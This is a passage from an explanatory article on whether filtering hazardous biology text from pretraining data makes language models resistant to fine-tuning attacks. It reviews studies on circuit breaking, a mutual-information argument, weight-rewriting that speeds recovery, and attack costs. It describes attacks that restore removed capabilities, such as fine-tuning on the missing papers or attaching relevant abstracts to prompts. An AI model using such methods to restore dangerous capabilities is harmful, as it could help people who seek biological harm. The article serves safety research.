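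O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on papers about the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks trained all the weights, and the other two trained a small add-on. The filtered models learned some of the biology but still finished with scores below the unfiltered baseline. By comparison, models defended with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals on harmful text, returned to the baseline after a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best defences of this kind.

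Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. In independent tests, fine-tuning on harmless data had defeated both TAR and RepNoise, so the filtered models' resistance is good evidence that filtering does more than hide the knowledge.

### What the filtering authors did not promise

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added a relevant abstract to each question, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. An attacker who has the right documents may therefore not need to fine-tune the model. Circuit breaking prevented this kind of attack, and adding it to a filtered model helped against several attacks. However, no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

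Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost anywhere.

Even 10,000 steps isn't much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 if the attacker already has the data. O'Brien and colleagues hope that getting the data will be the main obstacle. The benchmark they used, with its collection of papers, cost more than $200,000 to make.

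EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, is equally cautious in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post. The group claims "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness" and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

### Measuring what is left

These are measurements, and a guarantee would need a proof that some property of the released model forces every attack to be slow. Mutual information is a natural candidate for that property. It measures how much one learns about one quantity by observing another. For a correct label $Y$ and a model's output $Z$, it is

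$$I(Y;Z) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left after seeing the output. If the label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, $H(Y)$ is one bit. A model that always gets the label right has one bit of mutual information with it, and a model whose output is unrelated to the label has none. Zero is a demanding standard, because it means that nobody could get better-than-chance predictions out of $Z$ by any method of decoding it.

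In their October 2026 paper, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask whether zero mutual information at release implies a long recovery time. For unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, they use the formula above, with the model's internal signals as $Z$. For filtering, they measure the information the weights contain about the particular harmful dataset the developer left out. This information is exactly zero if that dataset is independent of everything that went into training.

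That is less reassuring than it sounds, because harmless text can teach a model a lot that is useful for a harmful task. Similarly, a student who hasn't seen tomorrow's exam has no information about which questions are on it, but may know the subject well from other books.

### The fastest equivalent model

Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $abX$ for an input $X$. Multiplying $b$ by ten and dividing $a$ by ten leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can greatly change the speed of an attack. If an attacker trains only $a$, starting from $a=0$, until the output equals $X$, each step of size $\eta$ closes a fraction $\eta b^2$ of the remaining gap. With $\eta=0.01$, each step closes 1 percent of the remaining gap if $b=1$, but a single step closes the whole gap if $b=10$. SpecDef, the curvature defence, also changes the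 weights without changing the outputs, but does so to make training harder.

This is a problem for any certificate that ignores parameterization. Mutual information $\gamma(x)$ has the same value for the released weights $x$ and for every equivalent version $T_g(x)$, so a certificate based on it guarantees the same number of steps, $B(\gamma(x))$, for all of them. It can be correct only if it holds for the fastest:

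$$B(\gamma(x)) \le \inf_{g}\, \tau^{\epsilon}\big(T_g(x);A\big).$$

Here $\tau^{\epsilon}$ is the recovery time under attack $A$, and $g$ ranges over the changes that leave the outputs the same. The guarantee could still be useful if even the version that recovers fastest took a long time to do so.

### No information, one step

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give an example in which the fastest version is as fast as possible. The input $X$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and the correct label is $Y=X$. The model outputs $aX$ and the developer releases it with $a=0$. Its output is then always zero, so it carries no information about the label. The attacker's loss is half the squared error, and since $X^2=1$, it simplifies to

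$$\tfrac12(aX-Y)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2.$$

The gradient is $a-1$, which equals $-1$ at release. One step of size 1 moves the weight to $0-1\cdot(-1)=1$, and the model is now right every time.

Recovery therefore takes one step for any threshold below the starting loss of one half. So a certificate based only on mutual information can't guarantee a recovery time longer than one step, even when the mutual information is zero.

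The example also applies to filtering. Suppose the model has a separate weight for some useful task, and only that weight is trained, on safe data, while $a$ stays at its initial value of zero. The released model is fully useful and independent of the harmful data, but an adversary can still recover the harmful capability in one step.

The attacker did have to supply the missing knowledge, as originally hoped, but there was very little to supply. The input already contained the answer, and a single example was enough to show the model how to use it. A language model trained on filtered data still learns a lot of chemistry and general biology, and it isn't clear how much of the rest an attacker would have to add. Adding thousands of unrelated facts would presumably take more than one example, but mutual information at release can be zero in either case.

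Models with equal information can even respond to training in opposite ways. In the model with output $abX$, setting the weights $(a,b)$ to $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$ gives an output of zero. From $(0,1)$, one gradient step of size 1 recovers the task. At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent never moves, although an attacker could start it by changing the weights slightly.

A model can also keep all the information about a harmful example and still be no quicker to retrain on it than a model that never had that information. Suppose a model with a single weight, starting at zero, trains on one harmful example with label $+1$ or $-1$ and then on 50 harmless ones that pull the weight back towards zero, all with step size 0.1. The weight ends at about 0.0005 or $-0.0005$. Its sign still gives the harmful label exactly, but the model's prediction is almost zero. Cutting the loss on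 the harmful example to 0.01 then takes 19 steps at the same step size, as many as for a model never trained on that example.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tried this on a small language model with a new final layer that started with no information about the topics of news articles. They varied only the scale of a fixed matrix in front of the trainable weights. At full scale, the typical attack passed 70 percent accuracy after one step. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took 306 steps, and at slightly smaller scales it didn't pass 70 percent within 500 steps. An attacker could eliminate the whole delay by choosing a larger step size, so the slow versions offered no lasting protection.

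### Rewriting the filtered model

None of this proves that a real filtered model is easy to retrain. To find out, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues took the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and changed their weights without changing their outputs, which requires no data or training. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 questions from the biology benchmark, in 293 updates, and kept another 100 for testing. The table gives averages over three runs with different data orders, except for the last column, which gives medians.

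| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one. Although the unfiltered model had trained on all the harmful text, once rewritten it took longer to reach 60 percent than the filtered model as released.

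Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights represent the model. They suggest that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once one accounts for this. In their milder discussion section, they describe the theorem as a limit on what information can certify by itself, and say that filtering may still slow attacks in other ways.

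### How much the test shows

The milder conclusion follows from the theorem, and the experiment supports it. The stronger one needs more evidence.

An attacker wants a model that can answer new questions, so held-out accuracy matters more than training accuracy. Rewriting the filtered model closed about 60 percent of the gap in held-out accuracy, leaving it six points behind the unfiltered model. With only 100 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about five points, so the remaining gap and much of the improvement could be due to chance.

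The comparison also favours the filtered model on learning speed, because Rosati, Carbo and colleagues didn't try to speed up the unfiltered one. A fair comparison would use the fastest version of each. If the unfiltered model also learns faster after a suitable change, filtering would regain some of its advantage.

All the runs used plain gradient descent on small batches with one step size. A larger step size might have helped the filtered model as much as rewriting it did. The same doubt applies to another experiment in the paper, in which rewriting the weights of BERT-Tiny, a very small model that had gone through unlearning, cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25. The attacker could choose between three step sizes, but the largest worked best both times, so an even larger one might have reduced the difference.

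Tests with a single optimizer can be badly misleading. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on unlearning, reports that plain gradient descent, at the step size tested, recovered nothing from any of the models, including those from which another optimizer recovered the removed knowledge. The attack on the filtered models did work, but a different optimizer could change the ranking.

Another problem is that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered without knowing biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full benchmark, and that three other language models could all answer 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. They dropped those 405 questions from their main multiple-choice test, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used the full set. Fine-tuning on a thousand such questions may teach a model to spot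 patterns in the answers rather than much biology. The filtered model as released ended at 45.3 percent, about the same as always choosing the longest answer.

The attack was also far shorter than the original ones, with 293 updates on four questions each instead of up to 10,000 steps on scientific papers. Rewriting the weights might give the attacker an advantage that shrinks over a long attack, or one that lasts throughout. Repeating the long attack on rewritten versions of both models, with the easily guessed questions removed, would answer most of these objections.

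O'Brien and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly as of early December 2026. EleutherAI had invited other researchers in its post to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than the original experiments suggested, and this may well be one. At the very least, a developer who reports that a filtered model learns slowly now has to show that the slowness isn't specific to one way of writing down its weights.

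### What other tests say about filtering

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Its best method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the figure was 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. Rathi and Radford also found filtering ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

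But being ten times better than unlearning may still offer little protection. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) let the attacker pick the best step size and schedule, and measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a billion-weight model with whole-document filtering, 100,000 tokens were enough, about a three-thousandth of the amount in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a model can probably get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style without learning many facts.

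Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding a penalty during the original training. After every 50 ordinary steps, one step made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text the filter had removed. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model lost little of its general ability. But two million tokens is still a small dataset, and rewriting the weights might speed up this attack too.

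Maiwald and colleagues studied models that process protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, then measured what it cost to restore the lost performance by fine-tuning on viral proteins. The cost rose with the size of the model, but even with 3 billion weights it was less than $80. On one task, fine-tuning on labelled data about non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of the performance gap with the unfiltered model. So an attacker doesn't always have to supply exactly what the developer removed.

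### The cost of the missing data

If filtering gives any protection that rewriting the weights can't remove, it probably comes from the cost of the data. A faster version of the model is no use to an attacker who has no suitable training data. The computing would cost $50 and the data perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, by O'Brien and colleagues' estimate.

However, this depends on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein data is already public. An attacker who does pay for a dataset can share it, as people already do with altered models.

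Recovery time counts only steps, so it doesn't measure how much data an attacker needs. A guarantee for filtering would have to specify that amount for every way of writing the weights and every way of training them. The theorem about mutual information doesn't rule out such a guarantee, but none of these papers proves one.
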